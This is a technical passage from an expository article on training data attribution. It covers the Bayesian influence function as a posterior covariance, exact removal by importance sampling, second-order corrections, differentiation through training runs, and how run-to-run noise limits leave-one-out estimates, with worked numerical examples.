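$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_s[\phi]}{\partial s_i} = -\frac{\int \phi\,\ell_i\,q_s\,dw}{\int q_s\,dw} + \frac{\int \phi\,q_s\,dw}{\int q_s\,dw}\cdot\frac{\int \ell_i\,q_s\,dw}{\int q_s\,dw} = -\big(\mathbb{E}_s[\phi\,\ell_i] - \mathbb{E}_s[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}_s[\ell_i]\big).$$

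The bracket is the definition of a covariance. At $s = 1$, this is the Bayesian influence function:

$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,\phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi(w),\,\ell_i(w)\big).$$

The second term comes from normalisation. Without it, adding a constant to $\ell_i$ would change the answer, although a constant has no effect on the posterior.

The derivation uses no minimum, Hessian or Gaussian, but it requires differentiating inside the integrals. In *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017) show that this is valid if integrable functions bound the integrand and its derivative. They credit earlier versions of the result to several statisticians, starting with Diaconis and Freedman in 1986.

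The same proof covers the localised posterior, because the penalty that replaces the prior doesn't contain $s_i$. With tempering, the loss on example $i$ enters as $\beta s_i \ell_i$, so the derivative is $-\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \ell_i)$. The algorithm that Kreer and colleagues publish computes the covariance but omits the factor $\beta$. This doesn't change the ranking of examples, but anyone who wants the size of the change has to multiply by $\beta$, which is only 0.0042 in their CIFAR-10 run.

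### Why fluctuations predict a response

It may seem odd that samples drawn with all the data in place contain information about a different dataset. But changing $s_i$ doesn't create any new settings of the weights. It only changes how probable the existing ones are. Raising $s_i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ multiplies the probability of each setting by $\exp(-\varepsilon\ell_i(w))$, which after normalisation is approximately

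$$1 - \varepsilon\big(\ell_i(w) - \mathbb{E}[\ell_i]\big).$$

Settings that do worse than average on example $i$ lose probability to settings that do better. If $\phi$ tends to be high where $\ell_i$ is high, the average of $\phi$ falls. If the two are uncorrelated, probability still moves, but the resulting increases and decreases in the average of $\phi$ cancel to first order.

Physicists call this the static fluctuation–response relation. *Patterning in Practice* explains the term "susceptibility" with the example of a magnet in an external field. The natural fluctuations of the magnetisation without the field predict how strongly it will respond to a weak one. Baker and colleagues prove the corresponding identity for a small shift of the whole data distribution.

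The sign is easy to get wrong. As with the classical formula, the predicted effect of removing an example is minus its influence, which here is plus the covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{-i}[\phi] \approx \mathbb{E}[\phi] + \mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \ell_i).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{-i}$ is the posterior average without example $i$. In the example of the van mislabelled as a truck, let $\phi$ be the probability of "truck" for the new van photograph. Sampled networks that fit the wrong label well have a low $\ell_i$ and will probably also give the new photograph a higher probability of "truck". The covariance is then negative and the influence positive, so removing the mislabelled image should lower that probability. Statisticians usually write the formula with log-likelihoods instead of losses, which reverses the sign of the covariance.

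The influence of an example on its own loss is $-\mathrm{Var}(\ell_i)$, so a small increase in an example's weight can never raise its own average loss. When $\phi$ is the loss on another example $j$, the covariance is symmetric in $i$ and $j$. A training image therefore influences the loss on a test image exactly as much as the test image would influence the loss on the training image if it were given a small weight in the training set.

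A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so if $\phi$ hardly varies across the sampled weights, no example has much influence on it. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives a correlation between −1 and 1. Kreer and colleagues use it in their qualitative comparisons because a few examples with highly variable losses can dominate the raw covariances. The correlation is better for finding related examples, but unlike the covariance, it doesn't predict the size of a change.

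### Four numbers

Suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and a single weight $w$ has loss $\tfrac12(w-x_i)^2$ on each. With a flat prior, the posterior is a Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 1/4. Write $w = 3 + u$, so that $u$ has mean 0 and variance 1/4. The loss on the 6 becomes

$$\ell_6(w) = \tfrac12(u-3)^2 = \tfrac12u^2 - 3u + \tfrac92.$$

For the observable $\phi = w$, only the term $-3u$ contributes to the covariance, because $u$ and $u^2$ are uncorrelated under a symmetric distribution. The covariance is $-3 \times \tfrac14 = -0.75$, so the predicted mean without the 6 is 2.25. The exact answer is 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

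The average of the observable $(w-3)^2$ is the posterior variance, 0.25. Without the 6, the posterior has mean 2 and variance 1/3, so the average rises to $1 + \tfrac13 = 1.333$. With $u = w-3$, the covariance is that of $u^2$ with $\tfrac12u^2$, which is half the variance of $u^2$, or 0.0625. The predicted average is therefore 0.3125. The predicted change is in the right direction but is less than 6 percent of the true rise. The classical formula predicts no change at all, because the slope of $(w-3)^2$ is zero at the trained value $w^* = 3$.

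Removing the 6 widens the posterior, which adds 0.083 to the average, and moves its mean by 1, which adds $1^2 = 1$. The covariance falls short because it includes only the effect of the widening, estimated at 0.0625. It leaves out the effect of the movement because the squared distance has zero slope where the movement starts.

Statisticians first used covariances of this kind to measure how sensitive a posterior is to its prior and to single observations, and later to estimate how much a posterior average would vary if someone collected the data again. Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, multiply the covariance with each observation's log-likelihood by the number of observations and call the result an influence score. The variance of the scores, divided by the number of observations, estimates the sampling variance of the posterior average.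 For the mean in this example, the scores are −2, −1, 0 and 3. Their variance is 3.5, and dividing by 4 gives 0.875. The posterior variance is only 0.25 because the model assumes measurement noise of variance 1, while the four numbers are far more spread out. So the scores can show that a model's uncertainty is too small, and computing them takes only one run of a sampler, whereas the usual alternative, the bootstrap, takes a new run for each resampled dataset. *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) extends the method to data that come in clusters.

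The covariance identity was well established before anyone applied it to large networks. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses Bayesian principles to derive a general equation for a model's sensitivity to its data, and uses sensitivities estimated during training to predict performance on unseen test data. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife already uses their covariance. Their claimed contributions are the local version, which applies to a single trained checkpoint, and its use on large language models.

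### Removing an example exactly

There is also an exact formula for removal, and it uses the same samples. Deleting example $i$ takes the factor $\exp(-\ell_i(w))$ out of the posterior, which is the same as multiplying by $\exp(\ell_i(w))$ and normalising again:

$$\mathbb{E}_{-i}[\phi] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(w)\,e^{\ell_i(w)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\ell_i(w)}\big]}.$$

With $T$ sampled settings $w_1,\dots,w_T$, this becomes a weighted average in which draw $t$ counts in proportion to $e^{\ell_i(w_t)}$. The draws that fit example $i$ worst count most, because including the example had lowered their probability the most. For the removal of a group, the exponent is the sum of the group's losses. For a tempered posterior, the exponent is multiplied by $\beta$.

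This method is called importance sampling. Giordano and colleagues show that as the perturbation gradually increases, the weighted average traces a curve whose slope at the starting point is exactly the sample covariance computed from the same draws. The covariance method therefore approximates this curve by its tangent at that point.

The curve would always be preferable if the draws were unlimited. In practice the exponential can give nearly all the weight to a few of them. A common measure is the effective sample size,

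$$T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_t r_t\big)^2}{\sum_t r_t^2}, \qquad r_t = e^{\ell_i(w_t)},$$

which equals $T$ when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single draw has everything. If $\ell_i$ has a Gaussian distribution across the draws with variance $v$, the effective size is about $Te^{-v}$ for large $T$. A variance of 0.1 keeps 90 percent of the draws, a variance of 1 keeps 37 percent, and a variance of 5 keeps less than 1 percent.

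Reweighting can fail badly even in the example with four numbers. Removing the 6 moves the posterior mean by two standard deviations and reduces the effective sample size to 1/428 of the number of draws. The lowest of 100 independent draws will typically be around 1.75, but a third of the posterior without the 6 lies below that value, and reweighting can't put probability where there are no draws. If we remove both the 3 and the 6, the weights have infinite variance, even though the posterior for the remaining 1 and 2 is an ordinary Gaussian. Giordano and colleagues make the same point about changes to a prior, and call importance sampling useless when the change moves the posterior far from the original draws.

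Groups of examples are harder to remove than single examples because their losses add up in the exponent. The variance of the sum of $k$ losses grows in proportion to $k$ if they vary independently, but in proportion to $k^2$ if they rise and fall together. The night photographs are probably closer to the second case, since a network that handles darkness badly will do worse on all of them.

Tempering makes reweighting much easier. In the CIFAR-10 run of Kreer and colleagues, if 5,000 of the 47,500 images are removed, the exponent in each draw's reweighting factor is the group's average loss multiplied by 5,000 × 0.0042, or about 21. Under the Gaussian approximation, the effective sample size stays above a third of the number of draws as long as that average loss has a standard deviation below 0.048 across them. Reweighting may therefore be practical for a distribution this tempered, and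 it needs only the losses that the sampler has already recorded. But the answer is exact only for the chosen posterior. A localised posterior is still centred at the old $w^*$, and if training without the night photographs would reach a distant solution, the draws contain no information about it.

### How far to trust a straight line

The covariance gives the slope at full weight, but removing a data point takes its weight all the way to zero, and the slope can change along the way. With weight $s$ on the 6, the posterior mean of the four-number model is $(6+6s)/(3+s)$, whose slope is $12/(3+s)^2$. The slope rises from 0.75 at $s=1$ to 1.33 at $s=0$, because the total evidence shrinks as the 6 loses weight and the posterior mean moves more easily. Extrapolating from the slope at $s=1$ therefore underestimates the effect of removing the 6.

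The same model shows how the error grows with the size of the group removed. Suppose we remove a fraction $f$ of the observations, and their mean lies a distance $d$ above the overall mean. The linear prediction is a fall of $fd$ in the mean, and the true fall is $fd/(1-f)$. The prediction is therefore too small by 1 percent when we remove 1 percent of the data, and by half when we remove half. This rule is specific to a Gaussian mean with a flat prior, but other models should also respond more steeply as we remove the data constraining them.

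A second derivative improves the estimate. Iba (2023), in *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, sets out the expansion, building on Giordano and Broderick. In terms of losses, the prediction for removing a group $S$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{-S}[\phi] \approx \mathbb{E}[\phi] + \sum_{i\in S}\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ell_i) + \frac12\sum_{i,j\in S}\kappa(\phi,\ell_i,\ell_j),$$

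where $\kappa$, a third-order cumulant, is the average product of the three quantities' deviations from their means. The sampler already records everything needed to estimate it, although estimates of third-order averages are usually noisier than estimates of covariances.

| Observable | Average with all four numbers | Exact average without the 6 | Covariance prediction | With the second-order term |
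|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ | 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.06 |
| $(w-3)^2$ | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.31 | 0.89 |

The terms with $i \neq j$ describe interactions, which the linear formula leaves out because it adds up the effects of single removals. In the four-number model, removing the 3 alone leaves the mean at 3, and its covariance with $w$ is zero. But if the 6 has already been removed, removing the 3 lowers the mean from 2 to 1.5. The linear formula gives 2.25 for removing both, the same as it gives for removing the 6 alone. The second-order formula gives 1.875 for removing both.

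Iba also arranges the covariances between all pairs of training log-likelihoods in a matrix $W$ and studies the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a pattern of changes to the example weights. If a few of these patterns account for nearly all the variation, they are enough to describe how the posterior responds to any small reweighting of the data.

There is some evidence that a linear prediction can stay accurate over large changes. Giordano and colleagues changed one prior setting in a regression model fitted to a large industrial dataset, and compared the linear prediction with the result of refitting the model. The prediction was reasonably accurate even when the estimates moved by far more than two standard deviations. However, they changed the prior rather than the data, and used variational Bayes, a faster approximation to the posterior. They also caution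 that the accuracy may not carry over to other cases.

The theoretical guarantees are weaker for models with many parameters. Giordano and Broderick consider changing all the example weights slightly at once, as resampling does. With a fixed number of parameters and other regularity conditions, they prove that the error of the linear approximation becomes negligible as the data grow. They also study models with a separate parameter for each small group of observations, where the number of parameters grows with the data and the posterior for many of them never narrows. In these models, each pair of observations contributes about $n$ times as much to the error, and the total error can settle at a non-zero constant while the linear term shrinks. They expect the error to be small when the posterior for those parameters is narrow, and their experiments support the method's practical use. A neural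 network with more weights than training examples doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions, but it isn't clearly a model with separate parameters for each group either.

### The classical formula as the leading term

Taylor expansion shows what the covariance adds to the classical influence function. Assume for now that $w^*$ is a minimum of the total loss with an invertible Hessian $H$, and replace the posterior with its Laplace approximation, a Gaussian with mean $w^*$ and covariance matrix $H^{-1}$. Write $u = w - w^*$ and expand both quantities to second order:

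$$\phi(w) \approx \phi(w^*) + g_\phi^\top u + \tfrac12u^\top H_\phi u, \qquad \ell_i(w) \approx \ell_i(w^*) + g_i^\top u + \tfrac12u^\top H_i u.$$

Here $g$ stands for a gradient and $H_\phi$ and $H_i$ for the Hessians of the observable and of the single loss, all at $w^*$. The constants drop out of the covariance. The two linear terms have covariance $g_\phi^\top H^{-1}g_i$. A linear term paired with a quadratic one gives zero, because the odd moments of a centred Gaussian vanish. The two quadratic terms give a trace, so

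$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,\phi) \approx -g_\phi^\top H^{-1}g_i - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H_\phi H^{-1}H_i H^{-1}\big) - \cdots$$

The first term is the classical influence function. For the four numbers, $H = 4$ and $H_i = 1$, and the expansion is exact because every loss is quadratic. When $\phi = w$, the influence is just the first term, 0.75, so the classical and Bayesian predictions agree. When $\phi = (w-3)^2$, the first term is zero and the whole influence, −0.0625, comes from the trace term.

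Since $H$ is a sum over the training examples, it grows in proportion to $n$. If the number of weights stays fixed, the classical term is therefore of order $1/n$ and the trace term is of order $1/n^2$. But in a network with millions of weights, the trace sums contributions from millions of directions, so this scaling doesn't guarantee that it is small. The trace also matters when the gradients vanish. If a network trained on squared error fits every training example exactly, every $g_i$ is zero, so every classical influence at $w^*$ is zero, but the trace term can still be non-zero.

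The trace is only part of the next correction. Kreer and colleagues leave the remaining terms of the Gaussian calculation in an unevaluated sum, and some of these are also of order $1/n^2$, such as the covariance of the linear term in $\phi$ with the cubic term in $\ell_i$. The Gaussian approximation also removes any skewness from the posterior. Giordano and Broderick's expansion of a posterior average keeps the third derivative of the log posterior, which contributes at the same order as the curvature of the observable. The trace formula helps explain what kind of information the covariance contains, but adding it to a classical influence function wouldn't reproduce the Bayesian one.

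For the localised posterior, the penalty adds $\gamma I$ to the Hessian. At $\beta=1$ the leading term becomes

$$-g_\phi^\top(H+\gamma I)^{-1}g_i,$$

which is the damped influence function, and the trace term has the same substitution in both places. With tempering, and with the factor $\beta$ restored in front of the covariance, the leading term is

$$-\beta\,g_\phi^\top(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}g_i = -g_\phi^\top\Big(H+\frac{\gamma}{\beta}I\Big)^{-1}g_i.$$

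The damping strength is $\gamma/\beta$ relative to the Hessian of the total loss, or $\gamma/(n\beta)$ relative to the Hessian of the average loss. In the CIFAR-10 run, $\gamma/(n\beta)$ is $10{,}000/200 = 50$, the same curvature at which the data and the penalty balance. Kreer and colleagues describe the damping as vanishing, which is right if $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma$ stays fixed while the data grow. It doesn't vanish in their experiments, where they set the product $n\beta$ directly to a value far below $n$.

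### A minimum with no curvature

This expansion fails when the Hessian is zero, but the covariance can still be used. For instance, if $n$ identical examples each have loss $w^4$, the total loss $nw^4$ has its minimum at $w^*=0$, where its second derivative $12nw^2$ is zero. With a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to $\exp(-nw^4)$, a proper distribution with all its moments finite, so the covariance between an example's loss and the observable $w^2$ is finite.

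Substituting $w = n^{-1/4}v$ removes $n$ from the exponent and leaves a fixed distribution proportional to $\exp(-v^4)$. Under it, the averages of $v^2$, $v^4$ and $v^6$ are about 0.3380, 0.25 and 0.2535. The influence of one example is therefore

$$-\mathrm{Cov}(w^2,w^4) = -n^{-3/2}\,(0.2535 - 0.3380\times0.25) \approx -0.169\,n^{-3/2}.$$

A direct calculation confirms it. The average of $w^2$ is $0.338\,n^{-1/2}$, and its derivative with respect to $n$ is $-0.169\,n^{-3/2}$. With ten examples the average is 0.1069. Removing one raises it to 0.1127, close to the 0.1122 that the covariance predicts.

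The response is larger because the minimum is flat. If each example had the loss $\tfrac12w^2$ instead, the average of $w^2$ would be $1/n$ and the influence would be $-1/n^2$. At $n = 10{,}000$, the influence in the flat model is about 17 times as large as in this quadratic one.

The classical formula is undefined here because it divides zero by zero. Damping makes it defined, but the result is zero for every damping strength, because the gradients of $w^2$ and $w^4$ both vanish at the minimum. The damped trace term is also zero, since the second derivative of $w^4$ is zero there. Zero is correct for the single best setting of $w$, because the minimum stays at 0 however many examples there are. The response is entirely a change in the spread of the posterior, and it is useful for predicting retraining only if retrained networks spread out similarly.

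Localisation can suppress even this response. A penalty $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}w^2$ strong enough to outweigh the data makes the distribution nearly Gaussian with variance $1/\gamma$, so the covariance of $w^2$ with $w^4$ is about $12/\gamma^3$. With 10,000 examples at $\beta = 1$, a penalty with $\gamma = 10{,}000$ reduces the response by a factor of about 14,000, while one with $\gamma = 10$ reduces it by only about 4 percent.

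## The spread of outcomes when training is repeated

A posterior spreads over many settings of the weights because the data don't determine which one is right. Repeated training also produces many different networks, but it does so because each run starts from new random weights and takes the examples in a new order. The two spreads may not match, so a question about different training data can mean three different things.

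Let $\xi$ stand for all the random choices in a training run, which a program can repeat exactly by reusing its random seed, and let $A(s,\xi)$ be the final weights after training with example weights $s$. The same-seed question is what $\phi(A(s,\xi))$ would have been under a different $s$, with the same $\xi$ that produced the actual network. The repeated-training question is how the distribution of $\phi(A(s,\xi))$ over random $\xi$ would shift. The posterior question is how the average $\mathbb{E}_s[\phi]$ would shift, and this average does not involve a training program.

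The answers can differ even for a model with one weight. Suppose the total loss on all but one training example is $\tfrac14(w^2-1)^2$, which is lowest at $w=1$ and $w=-1$, and the remaining example has loss $w^2$. With that example included, the total loss has a single minimum at $w=0$. Training uses gradient descent with small steps, run to convergence from a random start that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The posterior has a flat prior and $\beta=1$.

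| Question | With the example | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Same seed, start at 0.3 | $w=0$ | $w=1$ |
| Same seed, start at −0.3 | $w=0$ | $w=-1$ |
| Repeated training | average $w$ is 0, average $w^2$ is 0 | average $w$ is 0, average $w^2$ is 1 |
| Posterior | average $w$ is 0, average $w^2$ is 0.47 | average $w$ is 0, average $w^2$ is 1.04 |

Removing the example moves the outcome of every run by one unit, but the mean over many runs stays the same and only the spread grows. The posterior, which was already wide, becomes wider.

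Unrolled differentiation, which follows the derivative through the steps of one run, addresses the same-seed question. The covariance formula of Kreer and colleagues addresses the posterior question. In this model it predicts that the average of $w^2$ will rise from 0.47 to 0.78, a little over half of the true rise. Training many times is the sure way to answer the repeated-training question, but Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that methods that need less compute already approximate the answer.

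*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws the lesson from this literature that researchers should specify the target before choosing how to approximate it. The paper also describes a case that none of the three questions covers, in which a learner's behaviour affects which data it receives next, so changing one example can change later ones.

### Differentiating through a single run

Write one step of gradient descent with example weights as

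$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\alpha_t}{m}\sum_{k\in B_t}s_k\nabla\ell_k(w_t),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate and $B_t$ a batch of $m$ examples. Keep the starting weights and all the batches fixed, and let $r_t=\partial w_t/\partial s_i$ be the response of the weights at step $t$ to the weight of example $i$. The starting weights don't depend on the data, so $r_0=0$. Differentiating the update at $s=1$ gives

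$$r_{t+1} = (I-\alpha_t H_t)\,r_t \;-\; \frac{\alpha_t}{m}\,\mathbb{1}[i\in B_t]\,\nabla\ell_i(w_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's average loss. The last term is a new push from example $i$, which appears only when the example is in the batch. The factor in front of $r_t$ carries earlier pushes forward. It shrinks them in directions where the loss curves upwards gently and amplifies them where it curves downwards.

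With the numbers 2, 4 and 9 in every batch, a start at $w=0$ and a learning rate of 0.5, $w$ goes to 2.5 and then 3.75. The response of $w$ to the 9 goes from 0 to 1.5 and then 1.83. Repeating the two steps with the 9 given zero weight produces 1.67 instead of 3.75, a fall of 2.08. Unrolled differentiation predicts a fall of 1.83, while the classical formula evaluated at 3.75 predicts 1.75. After ten steps the response is 1.35, close to the classical 1.33, because training has almost reached the minimum. Unrolled differentiation therefore doesn't require training to reach a minimum, so it avoids one of the main objections to the classical formula.

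The recursion follows one training example at a time. For attribution, it is usually better to run the chain rule backwards from one test loss through all the training steps, because a single pass gives a score for every training example. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes this backward pass exactly. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues tested it in *MathaMAGICal* (2026) on language models with 86 million and 152 million weights, trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic.

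The method broke down over a full run of the smaller model. The backward derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.45 percent multiplies a number by about $10^{59}$, while a 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about $3\times10^{38}$. As a result, 44.7 percent of the scores were not finite. Clipping the derivative during the backward pass made all the scores finite, but their rank correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each figure rests on only 12 retrained subsets, so it is compatible with correlations between about −0.4 and 0.7. The clipped scores are too uncertain to rely on, though they may contain some information.

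The method worked very well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues continued training the larger model for 100 steps from each of four checkpoints and removed random subsets of the new data. The median correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was at least 0.86 at all four checkpoints and at least 0.99 at three of them. Multiplying gradients at a single checkpoint, without following the steps, gave correlations near zero on the same subsets. In the smaller model, the method failed over 400 steps, with a correlation of −0.08, although the batch size had also changed.

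When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text under another seed, batch size or optimiser, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores lay between −0.01 and 0.09. Whether a block of text helped in one run therefore barely predicts whether it would help in the next. The kind of text was more consistent, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts over-represented at both extremes of the ranking in every run. This consistency is encouraging for the night photographs as a group, but an accurate answer about the mislabelled van in one run may be useless to anyone who plans to train again.

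### Effects lost in noise

Nguyen and colleagues had found the same problem in leave-one-out retraining. Using ensembles of 50 networks, they treated the effect of removing a training image as a random quantity with a mean and a variance. They used 150 images of three handwritten digits from MNIST and 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, and examined every pair of a training image and a test image, which gave 135,000 pairs for the digits and 250,000 for the photographs.

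For each pair, they tested whether the mean effect differed from zero. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least as large if the mean effect were actually zero, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. With random starting weights, the mean p-value for true leave-one-out effects was 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on the photographs.

When all runs started from the same weights and only the batches varied, the mean p-value for the digits fell to 0.025, so most of the noise in that experiment came from the starting weights. The benefit for the photographs is uncertain because the paper gives the corresponding mean as 0.487 in one place and 0.623 in another. Results were worse with larger models. A vision transformer with about 600,000 trainable weights had a mean p-value of 0.786 on the digits even when the starting weights were fixed. More data didn't help either. On the full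 MNIST set of 60,000 images, the mean p-value was 0.761 for a sample of 1,000 pairs.

These p-values are best read as a rough index of noise, because the test behind them is unusual. It compares each of the 50 networks trained with the image to each of the 50 trained without it and treats the 2,500 differences as independent, which exaggerates the evidence. The test also ignores the pairing of the networks. Each pair shares a start, so much of the variation between runs cancels in the mean difference, and ignoring this understates the evidence. If the 50 networks on each side were independent of one another, the two errors would cancel when paired losses had a correlation of 0.98. At higher correlations, images with no effect would give p-values that average more than 0.5, which may be why the photographs reached 0.692.

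The main conclusion doesn't depend on the test. For a typical pair, the standard deviation of the effect was larger than its average size, so a single retraining with one image removed mostly measures random variation between runs. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using attribution only for pairs whose effects are consistent across runs. Such pairs were rare but appeared in every experiment with the convolutional networks. There were almost none with the transformer.

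Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether methods that need less computation could recover the mean effect. They tried the classical influence function, two measures of how similar the gradients of two images are, and the effect of one additional training step on the image. None of the four methods' means correlated with the true mean. The gradient-based methods agreed much better with the additional training step. They attribute this to the difference between a local change and a change over the whole of training, which is essentially the warm-start gap that Bae and colleagues described. One of the similarity measures also varied far too little when training was repeated. On the digits, its mean p-value was 0.003, against 0.331 for the true effects.

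A lack of correlation with retraining has another possible cause, though, which is that the retraining results are themselves too noisy to correlate with anything. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) splits the output of a network trained on a dataset $S$ into an expected value and the noise of the run:

$$f(S,\xi) = F(S) + \varepsilon(S,\xi), \qquad \mathbb{E}_\xi[\varepsilon(S,\xi)] = 0.$$

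Averaging over $R$ runs divides the variance of the noise by $R$. Suppose the true effects of different examples have standard deviation $\tau$ and the noise in one comparison has standard deviation $\sigma$. A method that predicted every true effect perfectly would then have a correlation of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/(R\tau^2)}}$$

with the measured effects. If the noise is ten times the size of the signal, that comes to 0.22 with 5 runs, 0.58 with 50 and 0.91 with 500. Averages over as few as five runs are common in tests that remove large random subsets, where the effects are bigger, but for single examples five may be hopeless. Testing on more questions doesn't solve the problem, since all the questions share the same training runs and their errors are correlated.

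In a poster on their paper, Mlodozeniec and Reid attribute the poor record of influence functions against leave-one-out retraining to earlier work using too few samples. On their account, leave-one-out effects are noisy but real, and influence functions can predict them once there are enough runs. That is plausible, and it probably explains part of what Nguyen and colleagues saw, since their 50 networks came from only ten runs. It can't be the full explanation, because noise in the retraining results doesn't explain why the methods that need little compute agreed so well with a single additional step.

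Pairing runs that share a seed can give a more precise estimate from the same number of runs. The 2,550 runs behind *LoRIF* came in groups that shared their starting weights, data order and division into batches. When an example was absent, its batch had seven members instead of eight, so every later batch stayed the same. If two outcomes each have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, their difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. A correlation of 0.9 therefore gives the same precision as ten times as many unpaired runs. The average of the paired differences over 50 seeds estimates how the mean of repeated training shifts, although each pair measures the shift for only one seed.

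### Shifting a whole distribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose to stop treating the randomness as a nuisance. In their framework, which they call distributional training data attribution, a dataset determines a distribution over trained networks, and the task is to predict how that distribution changes when examples are removed. Let $X$ be the observable after training on all the data and $Y$ the observable after training without example $i$, both random because the runs are. They define the influence of the example as a difference between the two distributions and give three versions:

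- Mean influence is $\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Y]$.
- Variance influence is $\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(X)$.
- Wasserstein influence is the smallest root-mean-square distance that outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single number, one can estimate it by sorting two equally large sets of outcomes and pairing them in order.

In the model with two minima, removing the example has a mean influence of 0 on $w$, a variance influence of 1 and a Wasserstein influence of 1. A ranking by mean influence would put this example last, even though without it, no one could predict which of two opposite models a training run would produce. That would matter to someone who wants a classifier to behave predictably after every retraining.

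To estimate these quantities without retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train a set of networks on the full data and shift each one by its own predicted response to removing the example. The shifted networks approximate draws from the distribution without the example. The spread can change because the shift differs from run to run. They tested this by removing a subset of the data from UCI Concrete, a public dataset, on which they had trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete. The outputs of retrained networks were closer to the shifted outputs than to the original ones, both in their means and in Wasserstein distance, which compares whole distributions. This is a modest standard, because it only requires the prediction to be better than assuming that nothing changes.

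Even with a fixed seed, training is chaotic enough that a tiny change in the data can send a run into a different region of weight space. With a fixed batch size, deleting one example also moves every later example forward by one place, which changes all the following batches. A method that shifts the finished network can't reproduce a jump to a different region. But if jumps in each direction are about as likely with the example as without it, the overall distribution stays much the same, and shifting each network may still describe the systematic part of the change. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose which training examples to prune for vision transformers, and they chose better when they predicted distributions than when they held the seed fixed.

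*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), a later study of image generators, reports that removing the images with the highest attribution scores moved the distribution of retrained models further, and more coherently, than removing the same number at random. This also supports treating the distribution as something that data can shift, but a comparison with random removal doesn't test whether the scores predict the size or direction of the shift.

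The model with two minima shows what shifting can miss. Every run on the full data ends at $w=0$, where the example's gradient is zero, so after long training the predicted shift is zero for every network. The method would report no change in mean, variance or Wasserstein distance. It fails because of the size of the removal. The minimum stays at 0 as the example's weight falls from 1 to one half, and splits in two only when the weight falls further. Removing one example among 50,000 will rarely cause such a split, but removing a large group might.

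### What the theorems need

The case for using influence functions this way rests partly on two theorems. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove one about the recursion for $r_t$. It states that, under six assumptions, if a run converges to a local minimum of the loss, the response from unrolled differentiation converges to the classical influence function plus a component along flat directions. The loss can be non-convex and have many minima. In the influence function, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse Hessian, inverting the curvature where it isn't zero and ignoring the flat directions.

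The pseudoinverse fixes the problem in the earlier example with a product of two weights. For the numbers 2, 4 and 9, damping made the predicted effect of dropping the 9 depend on which pair $a, b$ training had reached. The pseudoinverse predicts that $ab$ falls by 1.33 for every pair on the hyperbola $ab=5$. The additional component along the hyperbola depends on the history of the run and may never settle, but it doesn't affect this prediction, because moving along the hyperbola leaves $ab$ unchanged to first order.

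The assumptions are much weaker than convexity, but real training still violates several of them. The learning rates must shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, as with rates proportional to $1/t$. The result holds in the limit of endless training, and real training stops long before that. The weights must also stay bounded. A classifier that can label every training image correctly can usually keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by making its weights larger, so the loss has no minimum without a penalty on their size. The derivative that overflowed in Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests that a language model's full training run can be far from the theorem's regime, where the response settles down.

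Another assumption is that the non-zero curvatures at the minima don't come arbitrarily close to zero. The product model satisfies this when the numbers average 5. If they average 0, the best pairs are those with $ab=0$, which form two crossing lines, and the curvature across each line is proportional to $a^2+b^2$. This curvature goes to zero as the pair approaches the crossing, so the assumption fails in one of the simplest singular models.

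The theorem also requires that the removed example's gradient have no component along the flat directions. If it has one, the other examples' gradients must cancel it. Removing the example then leaves a slope along those directions, and the weights keep moving for as long as training continues, so the response grows without limit. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that the requirement holds automatically for flat directions that come from a symmetry of the network, since moving along them leaves every example's loss unchanged. It can fail for directions that are flat because different examples' gradients cancel.

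Their other theorem is about a posterior instead of a training run. The posterior is proportional to $\exp(-\beta L)$ in the limit of low temperature, where $\beta$ is large and nearly all the probability lies close to the global minima. Suppose an example is given slightly less weight, and its loss is the same at all global minima. Shifting every draw by its classical influence function then approximates a draw from the new posterior. Among corrections that are linear in the change of weight, this one is the best as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

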